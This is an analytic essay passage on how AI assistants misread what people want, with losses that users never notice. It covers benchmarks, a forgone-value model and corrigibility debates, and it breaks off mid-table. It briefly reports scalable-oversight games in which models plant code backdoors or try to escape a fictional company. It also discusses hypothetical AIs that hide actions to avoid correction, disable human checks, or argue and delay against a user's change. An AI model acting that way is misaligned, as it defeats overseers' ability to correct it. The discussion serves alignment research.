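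A later paper, *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026), summarises the results for 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. It reports that their recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and that more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in six models, using separate scores for harm from omission and commission. A higher score means more harm.

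| Model | Average omission score | Average commission score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |

Every model did more harm by leaving things out than by recommending something harmful. The ranking of the models is less reliable. GPT-5.2's omission score includes 18 empty answers out of 125, each scored as 4, although the original study plan excluded empty answers. Without them, its average would be about 0.65, the lowest of the six. The AI judge that scored the answers, Claude Opus, also may not be neutral, since one of the models is another Claude.

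These results suggest that patients often can't spot an AI's worst medical errors by reading its advice. They can look up a drug that the AI recommends, but may not think to ask about a test that it never mentions. Some of these errors become obvious later, when an untreated illness gets worse, but others go unnoticed because the patient recovers anyway and doesn't find out that another treatment would have been quicker or less unpleasant.

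The benchmarks would probably miss a case like Susan's. A panel of doctors might well have marked her breast cancer surgery as appropriate, although it wasn't what she would have chosen. A medical benchmark can detect this loss only if its cases include what the patient wants and its scoring allows the right advice to differ between patients with the same disease.

### What simulated users can and can't show

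Simulated users let researchers measure a loss they could not otherwise see, using methods that would be impossible with real travellers. A typical travel task in ReSHAPE has more than ten trillion possible plans, and the researchers can calculate exactly how many the user would accept. They can also change one thing at a time, such as whether the agent asks questions or shows plans, while keeping everything about the user the same.

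The researchers also checked their simulated user against real people. They showed 20 students a description of a traveller and asked which of two plans that traveller would choose, one that met the original request or one that did not. The students chose the second plan 70% of the time when it offered a trade-off that suited the traveller, but only 18% of the time when it offered something the traveller didn't care about. People therefore usually seem to recognise the kind of trade-off built into the tasks.

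The check doesn't show how people would choose for themselves. The students could read the traveller's priorities and see both plans side by side, and the tenant in flat A has neither advantage. Even with that information, 30% of the students' choices went against the plan the simulated user preferred. The paper acknowledges that real people may change their minds as they see more options, judge similar plans inconsistently or settle for one that is good enough.

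Simulated users also give more helpful feedback than many real ones. A ReSHAPE user who accepts a plan with reservations may say what they didn't like. In one example, the user accepts a trip but says the restaurants' ratings are lower than they would normally look for. UserBench's travellers even volunteer a preference if the conversation stalls. A tenant who says only that the flat is fine gives the assistant much less information, so agents may do worse with real people than these experiments suggest. But a real tenant could explain a trade-off in their own words, which ReSHAPE's rules did not allow.

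These experiments measure how well agents find a better option when there is one, not how often people lose out in everyday life. ReSHAPE kept a task only if the missing trade-off led to a clearly better plan, so every user had something to lose by sticking to the original request. The shopping tests with one superior product also always included a better choice to miss. Estimating how often real requests rule out something better would require a sample of ordinary requests that were not selected for having a better option.

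The experiments also can't show how many people would be content with the worse option, because the researchers decide in advance what the simulated user will accept. Project Deal surveyed real people, but didn't directly measure how much they valued the things their agents didn't buy. To find out how many contented people would have preferred something else, researchers would have to let people accept one option, then show them the better one and ask whether they want to switch.

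## How the loss changes as the AI becomes more capable than the person

A more capable assistant can consider far more flats than a person could view. This might make the unseen loss larger, because the best flat it could have chosen is much better. It might also make the loss harder to notice, because even the flats it picks by mistake are very good. A simple model shows when these effects occur.

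### A model with more and more options

The model is an illustration and isn't meant to describe any real assistant. The AI evaluates n options, whose true values to the person follow a standard normal distribution, so the average option is worth 0 and about one in six is worth more than 1. The AI's estimates follow the same distribution, and their correlation with the true values is r. The estimates are useless when r is 0 and perfect when r is 1. The AI picks the option with the highest estimate.

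Let m(n) be the expected maximum of n draws from the distribution. An option with an estimate of e has an expected true value of r × e, so the AI's pick is worth r × m(n) on average. The best option is worth m(n) on average, which gives:

expected forgone value = (1 − r) × m(n)

The table uses r = 0.6 and a person who rejects anything worth less than 1.

| Options considered | Value of the best option | Value of the AI's pick | Forgone value | Picks the person rejects |
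|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.30 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.92 | 1.95 | 1% |

The loss triples, while rejections almost disappear. If rejections are the only correction signal, the AI gets the least evidence of its misreading when the loss is largest.

The loss grows slowly, however. Going from a thousand options to a million adds only 0.65, and the person loses 40% of what they could have had however many options there are. If commute and quiet scores vary equally and independently across flats, an assistant that reverses weights of 0.3 and 0.7 has an r of 0.72, so the person would lose 28%.

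The person may still be right to delegate. Someone who could judge ten options perfectly would get 1.54 on average. An AI with an r of 0.6 would get them 0.92 from the same ten, but 1.94 from a thousand and 2.92 from a million. It would overtake them at about 120 options. With a million options, it would match them even if r were only 0.32.

The table also measures the loss against the best option the AI considered, so it leaves out search loss. Suppose the city always has a million flats, and a weaker AI considers only a random sample of them.

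| Flats the AI considers | Search loss | Selection loss | Total forgone value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.62 | 3.94 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.30 | 2.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

The total loss now halves as the AI becomes more capable. The selection loss grows only because the AI finds good flats that it would previously have missed. For a fixed set of options, then, a wider capability gap doesn't increase the total loss, at least if r stays the same. It can do so when a more capable AI creates new options, for instance by designing drugs or writing plans that nobody could have produced before. In both cases, the person complains less as the AI becomes more capable.

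### Whether AI reads people better as it improves

A more capable AI may also understand people better. To keep the selection loss at 0.62, r would have to rise from 0.6 to about 0.81 with a thousand options and 0.87 with a million. But rejections would then fall even faster, to less than 1% with a thousand options. So fewer complaints would not show whether the AI had become better at understanding people or only at searching.

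Larger models seem to predict the preferences of groups better. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the answers of 75 model configurations with people's aggregate judgements about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. On average, a model ten times larger came about 21% closer to the human answers, although size explained only about half of the variation. *SimBench* (2025) found that larger models within a family were generally better at predicting how a group's answers would be distributed.

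Knowing what people generally like can raise r only up to a limit. Suppose half of the variation in how much a person values different options comes from tastes everyone shares, and half from the person's own tastes. An AI that knows the shared tastes perfectly but nothing about the individual has an r of √0.5, or 0.71. With a million options it would still lose 1.42 on average, and it could reduce this loss only by learning about the person.

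The evidence on how well AI models predict individuals is much more mixed. Some of it comes from "digital twins", AI models made to answer questions as a particular person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that giving a model a person's full data improved its accuracy about that individual only slightly. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which studied personality questionnaires, warns that a model can have a low average error just by giving typical answers. Models in *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) did worse at inferring preferences that went against stereotypes. If this also holds for choosing flats, people with unusual tastes would lose the most.

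Other results suggest that capability does help. In *LUNAR* (2026), strong models gained more than weak ones from extra records of a user's behaviour, and the weakest barely gained. *MyPCBench* (2026) asked models to work out unstated habits from a person's files, such as how much they usually tip. Claude Opus fully solved 82% of these tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 45%, but there were only 11 tasks. In *CUPID* (2025), more training and more computing time also helped models infer preferences from past conversations. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) found steady gains from model size, but none from extra reasoning ability.

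Progress isn't uniform, though. *AttuneBench* (2026) tested how well 11 models could predict people's preference rankings. Five models' rankings, including those from some companies' flagships, correlated negatively with the real ones on average, although two of these correlations were close to zero. In ReSHAPE, Gemini 3.1 Pro revised requests less well than Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer model from a cheaper line.

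*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could discover users' preferences by asking. The simulated users had hidden preferences about how a model should explain its answer, such as how much jargon to use. Each of 21 models answered once with no information about the user, once after a chance to ask questions over five turns, and once with the user's full preferences. In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task, the answers suited users less well after the chance to ask questions than with no information.

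Newer models were not reliably better at discovering preferences. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved on its generic answers in all ten tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than its generic answers in five. Models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more generally did better, so some of the failures may come from asking too few questions. Li and colleagues scored each model relative to its own generic answers, so a newer model could score lower and still give better answers overall. The models they tested are also old now, and preferences about explanations may be easier or harder to discover than preferences about flats.

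*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) closely resembles the choice between A and B. It contains 2,830 pairs of answers to users' questions, and in each pair one answer meets the user's personal criteria and the other ignores them. Human raters gave the answers that ignored the criteria average scores of 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness, but only about 1.5 for meeting the criteria. The best model picked the answer that met the criteria about 76% of the time, and larger models did not consistently beat smaller ones.

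However, the main test withheld the user's history, so it is weak evidence of how well models infer what a person wants. When Ma and colleagues provided the history, accuracy fell, but it recovered when a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely criteria. The models they tested mostly judge answers without knowing who asked, so they may have needed training to use the history.

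As models improve, r will probably rise, but more reliably for shared tastes than for individual ones. None of these studies measures r while the number of options grows, so they can't show whether selection losses are growing in practice. The number of options may not grow automatically. In the simulated restaurant market, most agents contacted only a few of the businesses on their lists.

### The optimizer's curse

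An AI that picks the option with the highest estimated value out of many will tend to pick one it has overrated. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that this happens even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that each would be right on average over many repetitions. *Optimizer's curse*, an online summary, quotes their example of three options that are all worth 0 and whose estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option is worth 0.85 less than expected on average.

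This disappointment is different from forgone value. When all three options are worth 0, the person forgoes nothing, whichever one the AI picks. For options whose true values are one point apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) correct the average disappointment from the 0.22 originally published to 0.54. That is less disappointment than when the options are equal, but the AI now picks a worse option 27% of the time, and the person loses at least one point each time.

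The curse becomes severe with many options. Suppose the AI considers a thousand options and makes unbiased estimates that correlate at 0.6 with the true values. On average, its highest estimate is 5.40, but the option it picks is worth only 1.94. A person who had heard the estimate would notice the difference, though they would usually accept the option.

Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards what one would expect before evaluating the option. Here the AI should multiply every estimate by 0.36, the square of r. It would then predict 1.94 and deliver 1.94 on average. But multiplying every estimate by the same number doesn't change their order, so the AI picks the same option and the person still loses 1.30. Because the predictions are now accurate on average, the adjustment also removes the disappointment that could have alerted the person.

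The adjustment does improve the choice if some estimates are less reliable than others. An AI should trust a high estimate based on one flattering photograph less than one based on a full survey, so the adjustment may put the surveyed flat first. To make the adjustment, the AI needs to know roughly how reliable its estimates are. If it knows that r is about 0.6, it can work out that it is probably missing an option worth 1.30 more, even though it doesn't know which one.

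### Rising expectations, shared errors and rare options

The model assumes the person's threshold stays at 1. If people come to expect whatever the AI delivers on average, they will reject about half of its picks no matter how many options it considers. The AI will keep receiving corrections, but the rejection rate will be the same whether the loss is 0.62 or 1.95.

People can judge the size of the loss from their expectations only if those expectations change with the quality of the best available option. Someone who rejects anything more than 0.5 below the best would reject 55% of picks from ten options, 83% from a thousand and 96% from a million. To do this, they would need to know how good the best option is, perhaps from friends who use a better assistant.

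The effect of correlated errors depends on what the errors have in common. An assistant that overrates every flat by the same amount still ranks them correctly. If ρ is the share of the error variance that is common to all the options, the AI chooses as well as one with independent errors and a correlation of:

r ÷ √(r² + (1 − r²)(1 − ρ))

For r = 0.6 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.73, which reduces the loss with a thousand options from 1.30 to 0.88.

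Errors that repeat from one choice to the next are more of a problem than errors that vary. If someone rents five flats over the years on the advice of an assistant that makes a different mistake each time, one of the flats will probably be very quiet, and they will discover how much they like that. They are less likely to find this out if the assistant always puts the commute first. The average loss per flat could be the same in both cases, but the person has less chance of noticing it in the second.

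The normal distribution also makes extreme values very rare. Suppose one listing in a thousand contains a mistake that makes the flat look far better than any real flat, although these flats are average overall. An AI that considers ten listings will almost never see such a mistake. With a thousand listings, there is a 63% chance of at least one, and with a million it is almost certain. The AI then picks a flat worth 0 on average, and the person loses an average of 4.86. They would reject 84% of these flats, so the loss would be large but easy to notice.

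Extreme true values have a different effect. Suppose one option in a thousand is worth 20, and the AI has a 50% chance of recognising each of these. With a thousand options, there is about a 24% chance that at least one exists and the AI recognises none of them. The person then usually gets an ordinary option that they are happy with and misses about 18 points. With a million options, about a thousand are exceptional, and the AI almost certainly recognises at least one. The unseen loss is therefore largest at an intermediate number of options, when the AI sees enough to come across an exceptional one but too few to be likely to find another if it fails to recognise the first.

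### When the AI leaves something out

If r is positive, the AI's average pick gets better as the number of options grows, even if the AI judges the person's preferences poorly. But r can be negative if the AI ignores something the person cares about. Suppose the assistant looks only at the commute, and flats with shorter commutes tend to be noisier, with a correlation of −0.5 between the commute and quiet scores. The best of a thousand flats for commuting would be 1.62 standard deviations noisier than average, and the best of a million would be 2.43. If the person's true weights are 0.3 for commute and 0.7 for quiet, both flats would be slightly worse for them than one chosen at random.

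Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the attributes trade off against each other. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could reduce that attribute further and use the freed resources to improve one that its objective includes.

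The paper's example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The best result is a score of 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the system counts only revenue and engagement, and no score can go below 0, it will end up with about 7.1 on each of those two and 0 on the others, for a total of about 14.

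The designers might accept a total of 14 if they didn't know that 20 was possible. But the loss can grow much larger if the neglected attributes can fall much further. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. The main condition is that a large enough change in any direction is either impossible or bad for the person. In their simulation, the total rises at first and falls later, so the designers could be pleased with the early results.

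The result applies more directly to an AI that allocates resources than to one that picks from a list. An AI that plans a city's budget can cut noise barriers to pay for trains, while an AI that helps someone rent a flat has to choose among flats whose noise levels and distances from the station are already fixed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can keep such a robot useful by regularly updating its objective to include what matters most to them at the time. This method requires a robot that doesn't waste resources and that changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. A more capable robot might not give them enough time. Even when the method works, it guarantees only that the person will end up better off than at the start, which could still be well short of the best result.

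### Checking an AI that is stronger than the checker

A person who can't judge the AI's choice could ask another AI to check it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied how the success of such checks depends on the capability gap between the two AIs. Language models played games in which a "Houdini" tries to evade a "Guard", and their ability was measured with Elo ratings, as in chess. A player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should win about ten games out of eleven.

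In Mafia, players try to identify a hidden enemy. In Debate, a judge decides which of two arguing models is right. In Backdoor Code, the Guard looks for hidden flaws in a program, and in Wargames it tries to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company. Engels and colleagues calculated how well a chain of checkers would do, with each trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. When the final system was 400 points above the first checker in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

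The results depended on more than the size of the capability gap. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more from general ability than the Guards did, mainly because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often. Those backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

These games are only a loose analogy for the flat, because the assistant isn't trying to evade anyone. A checker's job should be easier in that respect, since the assistant would readily explain its ranking and admit that it had seen B. But to judge flat A, the checker has to know how much the person values quiet, while a Guard looking for a backdoor already knows what would count as a flaw. A more capable checker would still prefer A to B if it also believed the commute mattered most.

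## Whether being able to correct the AI makes these losses tolerable

Some AI safety researchers expect AI systems to misread what people want, but think this is manageable as long as people can correct them. In the flat example, if the tenant in A found flat B and asked to move there, the assistant would accept the correction, update its estimate of the tenant's weights and arrange the move.

### The argument and where it comes from

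The argument has four premises:

1. An AI that tries to do what its principal wants will sometimes misread them.
2. The principal notices the misreadings that matter.
3. They notice while there is still time to put things right.
4. The AI accepts the correction.

If all four hold, an AI's mistakes about what people value are tolerable. This reconstruction draws mainly on Paul Christiano and Seth Herd, who both write about AI alignment.

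In *Corrigibility*, Christiano calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right AI, correct their mistakes, avoid unpleasant surprises, clarify their preferences and stay in control of their resources. Others use the word more narrowly, for an AI that lets people switch it off.

Christiano's main claim is that a sufficiently corrigible AI tends to become more corrigible. An AI that pursues a distorted version of someone's values will prefer to build successors with the same distortion. A corrigible AI may also have only a rough idea of what the person wants, but it knows they would like that idea to be more accurate, so it helps improve it. He compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam. He also thinks it is fairly easy to make an AI corrigible enough to start this process, since it doesn't need to know someone well to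 predict that they want the off button to work and don't want to be lied to.

Herd prefers an AI whose main goal is to follow its principal's instructions. Such an AI needs a less detailed picture of its principal than one that acts on the principal's values, because what someone wants done now is easier to work out than everything they care about. The principal can also tell it to explain itself, change or shut down. Herd agrees that an AI with the right values would be better, but he thinks it would be much harder to build. He also worries that an AI that follows instructions leaves fallible and selfish people in charge.

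Neither of them was trying to show that people would get the best available option. Christiano describes corrigibility as "a broad basin of attraction towards acceptable outcomes", and flat A is an acceptable outcome. He wanted to show that small errors need not end in disaster. His claim doesn't justify dismissing the tenant's loss of 1.6 points.

### What fails in flat A

Three of the premises hold in this case: the assistant misread the tenant, it would accept a correction, and the tenant could still move, but the tenant doesn't notice the mistake.

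Unnoticed mistakes aren't always small. If the city also had a flat worth 10, the tenant would lose 3.8 points by renting A and be just as content as before. One could reply that a mistake nobody notices doesn't matter, but that would make the premise true by definition, and the conclusion would then have no bearing on the tenant's loss.

The average amount that correction recovers is a product:

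value recovered = chance of noticing × chance that the AI complies × value still recoverable

Suppose the tenant has a 5% chance of coming across B, perhaps because a colleague lives there, and could then move without losing anything. An assistant that always complies recovers 0.08 points on average (0.05 × 1 × 1.6). Making it more corrigible in the narrow sense would not increase this amount, because that raises only the chance that it complies, which is already 1 here.

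### Describing the plan first

Herd proposes that an AI should work out what its principal means, describe its plan and wait for approval before doing anything important. In his example, an AI asked to cure cancer announces that it will use genetic engineering to painlessly eliminate the human population. The principal explains that they wanted humans to survive, and the AI looks for another approach.

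The check works because anyone can see that the plan is terrible. It also lets people object early enough to prevent the damage, which is a large benefit when the alternative is extinction. Herd adds that a horrified refusal is good evidence of what a person really values.

Approval is much weaker evidence, because the tenant would accept flat A whichever feature they cared about more. Asking them beforehand would get the same answer as asking afterwards. Susan presumably also agreed to her breast cancer surgery in advance.

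A description that includes the assistant's reasoning can do better, depending on what it includes.

| What the assistant says | What the tenant can tell |
|---|---|
| "I plan to rent flat A." | A is good enough |
| "I chose it for the short commute, which you care about." | This is true, so there is nothing to correct |
| "I treated the commute as more than twice as important as quiet." | The assistant has their priorities the wrong way round |

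The third description exposes the mistake even though the tenant hasn't heard of B. Choosing which assumption to mention is easy in this example because there is only one. A real assistant makes many, and would have to identify those that would change its choice if they were wrong. Describing the weights also wouldn't help if the assistant had them right but searched only one letting site. It would then need to say where it had looked, or show the tenant some alternatives.

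Following instructions closely can itself cause a loss. In the ReSHAPE travel tasks, users' original requests ruled out almost all the plans they would have accepted. An AI could follow such a request exactly, get approval for every step and still never mention a better trip. Herd wants the AI to act on what people mean, so the AI should sometimes look beyond the wording of a request. But it needs some knowledge of the person to tell when to do this, and following instructions was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

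### Letting the AI look for its own mistakes

An AI that is corrigible in Christiano's broad sense helps people clarify their preferences, so it should look for places where it has misread those preferences rather than wait for complaints. This reply is more promising, because the assistant has seen flat B and the tenant hasn't.

In the comments on *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a post by the AI alignment writer Wei Dai, Christiano explains how such an AI should reason once it has estimated someone's values. It should ask what to do given that the estimate is only its best guess, rather than which action is best according to the estimate. If the flat-hunting assistant asked only which action is best, it would rent flat A, but treating its estimate as a guess would lead it to consider checking with the tenant.

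The assistant checks with the tenant only if it is unsure enough about what they want. If it puts the chance that quiet matters more than commute at 40%, asking is worth 0.64 points. Suppose instead that it has previously rented the tenant a flat like A and wrongly treated their acceptance as a choice of A over B. It would then put the odds that commute matters more at 13.5 to 1, leaving about a 7% chance that quiet does, and asking would seem to be worth only 0.11 points. If it expects a question to annoy the tenant by 0.2 points, it will ask in the first case but not in the second. It is open to correction in both cases, but in the second it expects to learn too little to justify the annoyance.

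Dai doubted that an AI could learn to be helpful and stay safe under a training method that Christiano had proposed, in which an overseer breaks a task into small pieces and the AI learns from how the overseer handles them. Small pieces are safer because they leave less room for anything that could corrupt the overseer's judgement. But Dai argued that people can use much of what they know about helping others only when they see the whole task, just as a translator needs to see the whole sentence. He thought an overseer who saw only fragments would take requests too literally and misinterpret them "without realizing it".

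In his example, he asks an AI to make some money, and it hacks into his bank undetectably, not knowing that this is against his morals. Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence, not corrigibility. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack to avoid being corrected, or cut back on its usual ways of getting feedback. Christiano expected a competent AI to avoid this particular mistake, but didn't think anyone could rule out such mistakes in general.

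He said the same about moral decisions that an AI fails to recognise as important. It could destroy value by choosing wrongly, without realising it should have asked, and still not be acting incorrigibly. The flat assistant is in this position, though with much less at stake.

Another commenter, zhukeepa, argued that corrigibility depends on the AI knowing which decisions are important enough to check. Christiano disagreed, and he seems to be right if corrigibility is only a matter of what the AI is trying to do. But how much the person loses still depends on whether the AI recognises important decisions, since even a well-meaning AI won't ask about the ones it misses.

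Dai also asked how an AI that improvises its method of learning values could know the limits of that method. Christiano agreed that an AI may find it hard to recognise its own errors, but saw no reason to expect a simple, systematic error such as overconfidence. He accepted that the small core of reasoning he hoped to start from could not reliably detect ambiguities and errors, but expected the system to get better at this as it became more capable. Dai concluded that he had misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. Christiano thought the objection was reasonable but not decisive, and explained that he meant an AI that helps "to the best of their abilities", with no minimum level of success.

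By that standard, an assistant that never thinks to ask about noise can be perfectly corrigible. Corrigibility gives the AI a reason to look for its mistakes, but it also needs the skill to find them. Some of Dai's worry now looks dated, because current language models understand everyday requests far better than the literal-minded overseer he imagined. But asking the right question is a separate skill, and the models in the PrefDisco tests asked few questions even when they could.

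### How large an acceptable loss can be

Suppose a tenant never finds out that the AI passed over a better flat. They still have a decent one, and it is better than the one they would have found alone. For most everyday decisions, this is a good reason not to worry about the loss.

An accepted option can still involve a large loss. A person only accepts options that meet their threshold, so the most they can lose without complaining is the value of the best option minus that threshold. With the original four flats, this is 1.8 points (7.8 − 6). The limit rises with the value of the best option, which is why the unseen loss could triple in the earlier model while rejections almost disappeared.

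The loss also depends on whether the person can change course later. Suppose B is better than A by 1.6 points a year, and the tenant finds B after one year. If they stay in the city for four more years and lose 1 point by moving, switching gives them a net gain of 5.4 points. Susan also found the better option, but only after the operation, when it was too late to switch.

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider this problem for the future of humanity as a whole. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives, without war and with very little suffering. They argue that even this future could hold only a small part of the value humanity could have achieved, and that the people living in it might not feel that anything was missing.

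If it is better to have more happy lives, a civilisation that stays in one solar system may forgo billions of times the value it creates, but nobody alive will miss the people who never existed. A society could also ban the most valuable experiences, or treat digital minds much worse than it should. Its members could alter their own preferences so that mediocre circumstances satisfy them completely, which would leave them no reason to complain.

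Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best feasible future, which they define as one that goes better than 99.99% of the ways things could go. By their measure, a future has less than half the value of the best one if a gamble with a 50% chance of the best future and a 50% chance of extinction would be better than having that future for certain.

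They suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth has an average score of 0.82, but its value is only 0.1. If there are five factors and every score is equally likely, the average future is worth about 0.03, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures reach even half that. A single low score matters less in the choice between flats A and B, because a short commute can make up for some noise.

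The essay also describes a choice that might be impossible to reverse. The first wave of settlement in space could claim nearly all the resources humanity will ever be able to reach. If an AI helped divide them in a way everybody accepted, and people realized a century later that another division would have been far better, the owners at that point might have no reason to give anything back. The loss could then be permanent even if the AI accepted every correction.

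### Doubts about the missing value

Whether common-sense utopia is a small fraction of what is possible depends on one's moral views. If value grows in proportion to the resources used well, a mostly great future has to use most of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, in almost exactly the right way. A view that puts an upper limit on value is about as hard to satisfy if the limit applies to the whole universe, because humanity's share is so small that its contribution still grows roughly in proportion to the resources it uses.

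The limit could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. If good and bad things are totalled separately, each with its own limit, a civilisation spread across the stars could miss a mostly great future because one part in 10²² of its resources went to something bad. A view avoids this result if it subtracts the bad from the good before applying a low limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill find such a view implausible, partly because a tiny shift in the balance of good and bad could turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

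In one of several objections to a summary of the essay, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), OscarD proposed multiplying people's average welfare by a function that grows more and more slowly as the population increases. This avoids the sudden shift, and common-sense utopia could come close to the best possible future. MacAskill replied that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a view of this kind, and that it has other problems, such as probably implying that near-term extinction is good in expectation.

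In the summary, Moorhouse and MacAskill also admit to a strong intuition that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is better than a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction, though they think this intuition is mistaken. Someone who trusts the intuition more than the theory can reject their way of measuring value, and with it the claim that common-sense utopia falls far short of the best future.

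Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes the more basic objection that no theorist can calculate in advance which future is best, because people discover what is worth wanting by living different lives and arguing about them. The essay criticises *The Saturation View*, MacAskill's later theory that near-copies of existing lives add less and less value, but the same objection applies to *No Easy Eutopia*. If it is right, nobody can yet calculate the size of the loss. There could still be one, and the institute agrees that some futures are much better than others. The objection is also a reason to keep different ways of life available, which an AI could fail to do if it settled early on one that everybody accepted.

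Even on the demanding views, a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could still be far better than the present, and the joy in it would be just as real, as Moorhouse points out in a *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. One reader asks why anyone should aim for the best future, which is a narrow target, when steady improvement is more reliable. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* adds that the model of multiplied factors leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. Including those makes an AI that reliably delivers acceptable futures look better, because it at least avoids the worst ones.

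In the comments on the summary, Carl Shulman objected that if value depends on getting very many factors right, correcting one of them still leaves the future far from the best. Going from a ten-billionth of the possible value to a billionth is a tenfold improvement, but it gains almost nothing compared with a future in which people reliably get things right. MacAskill agreed that this would hold with 100 factors, but thought it might not with five.

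Moorhouse added that the expected value also rises if the factors go well or badly together. With five independent factors, the expected value is about 0.03. If all five always have the same score, it is about 0.17, even though no factor's average score is higher. A corrigible AI might have this effect if it helped people find mistakes of every kind. But if it shared people's blind spots, it could miss the same kind of mistake everywhere.

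A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, doubts that anyone needs to settle these questions now, because well-meaning people who control an AI that does what they intend can reflect and find the answers later. This applies the correctability argument to the whole future, and it has the same weakness, which is that contented people may never start looking for something better. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that the first generation able to make its values permanent might do so without much reflection. Waiting works only if the important choices stay open and people keep checking whether there was a better option.

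### Compared with an AI that trusts its own picture of people

Defenders of correctability can also argue that the alternative, an AI that acts on a learned model of someone's values, can misread those values just as easily and may resist correction.

Christiano argues that if an AI accepts correction only because this serves the values it has learned, even a slight difference between those values and the person's can make the two adversaries. He thinks this can also happen with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which an AI is uncertain about a person's values and infers them from the person's behaviour. The AI's assumptions about how behaviour reveals values will never be exactly right, so it may become confident in a conclusion that the person would reject.

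Suppose the tenant finds flat B and asks to move. An assistant that is certain the commute matters more would expect the move to reduce the tenant's wellbeing from 7.8 to 6.2. If it acted only on those numbers, it might argue, delay the application or stop mentioning quiet flats. A corrigible assistant would still arrange the move, and the tenant would gain 1.6 points.

Until the tenant finds B, however, both assistants leave them in A. The comparison is a good reason to prefer the corrigible assistant, but it doesn't reduce the unseen loss.

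The two kinds of AI may also be less different than they seem. An assistant that learns values but remains unsure about them has the same reason to ask questions as a corrigible one. Dai asked Christiano why Christiano's approach wouldn't turn into this kind of value learning. Christiano answered that the AI must also reject any step that takes control away from the person, such as ensuring that a "meddlesome human" can't stop it, even if the step would help achieve what it thinks the person wants. That is an important safeguard against an AI that resists correction, but to choose B, either kind of assistant has to understand the tenant well enough or be unsure enough to ask.

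### Which decisions the argument covers

The table applies the argument to cases in which the AI, or the adviser in its place, would willingly accept correction.

| Decision | Does the person notice the mistake? | Can they still put it right? | Does the argument cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting flat C, which the person would reject | Yes, immediately | Yes | Yes |
| Curing cancer by eliminating humanity, if the AI describes the plan first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
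| Ordering lunch from the worse café every day | Only if they try the other one or hear about it | Yes, from the next lunch | Only once they notice |
| Renting flat A | No | Yes, if they knew | No |
| Susan's operation | Yes, but afterwards | No | No |
| Dividing up the resources of space in a way that everybody accepts | Perhaps never | Probably not | No |

Correctability therefore works well for mistakes that people would object to, provided they find out before the damage is permanent. It also works reasonably well for choices that people make often and compare with their friends, such as where to eat, because someone will probably mention a better option eventually. It doesn't help when the result is acceptable and nothing brings the better option to the person's attention, or when a one-off decision removes the alternatives before anyone has compared them. If the tenant's loss of 1.6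 points is tolerable, it is because the loss is small, not because the assistant can be corrected.

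## Ways to reveal the better option

A corrigible assistant will move the tenant to flat B if they ask, but they first have to learn about B. The assistant could ask a question that exposes its mistake, or show the tenant the flats it passed over. If it does neither, the check has to come from outside, such as from a second AI or rules that require the assistant's maker to compare its results with others.

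### Asking the right question

In the earlier examples, the assistant decided whether to ask by estimating the odds that quiet mattered more than the commute. If it has no odds it can trust, it could use minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst-case forgone value is smallest. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes the worst case as what would happen if an adversary chose the person's preferences from all those still possible.

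Suppose the assistant knows only that the tenant's weight on commute lies between 0.2 and 0.8.

| Flat | Value at a weight of 0.2 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 0.8 | Worst-case forgone value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
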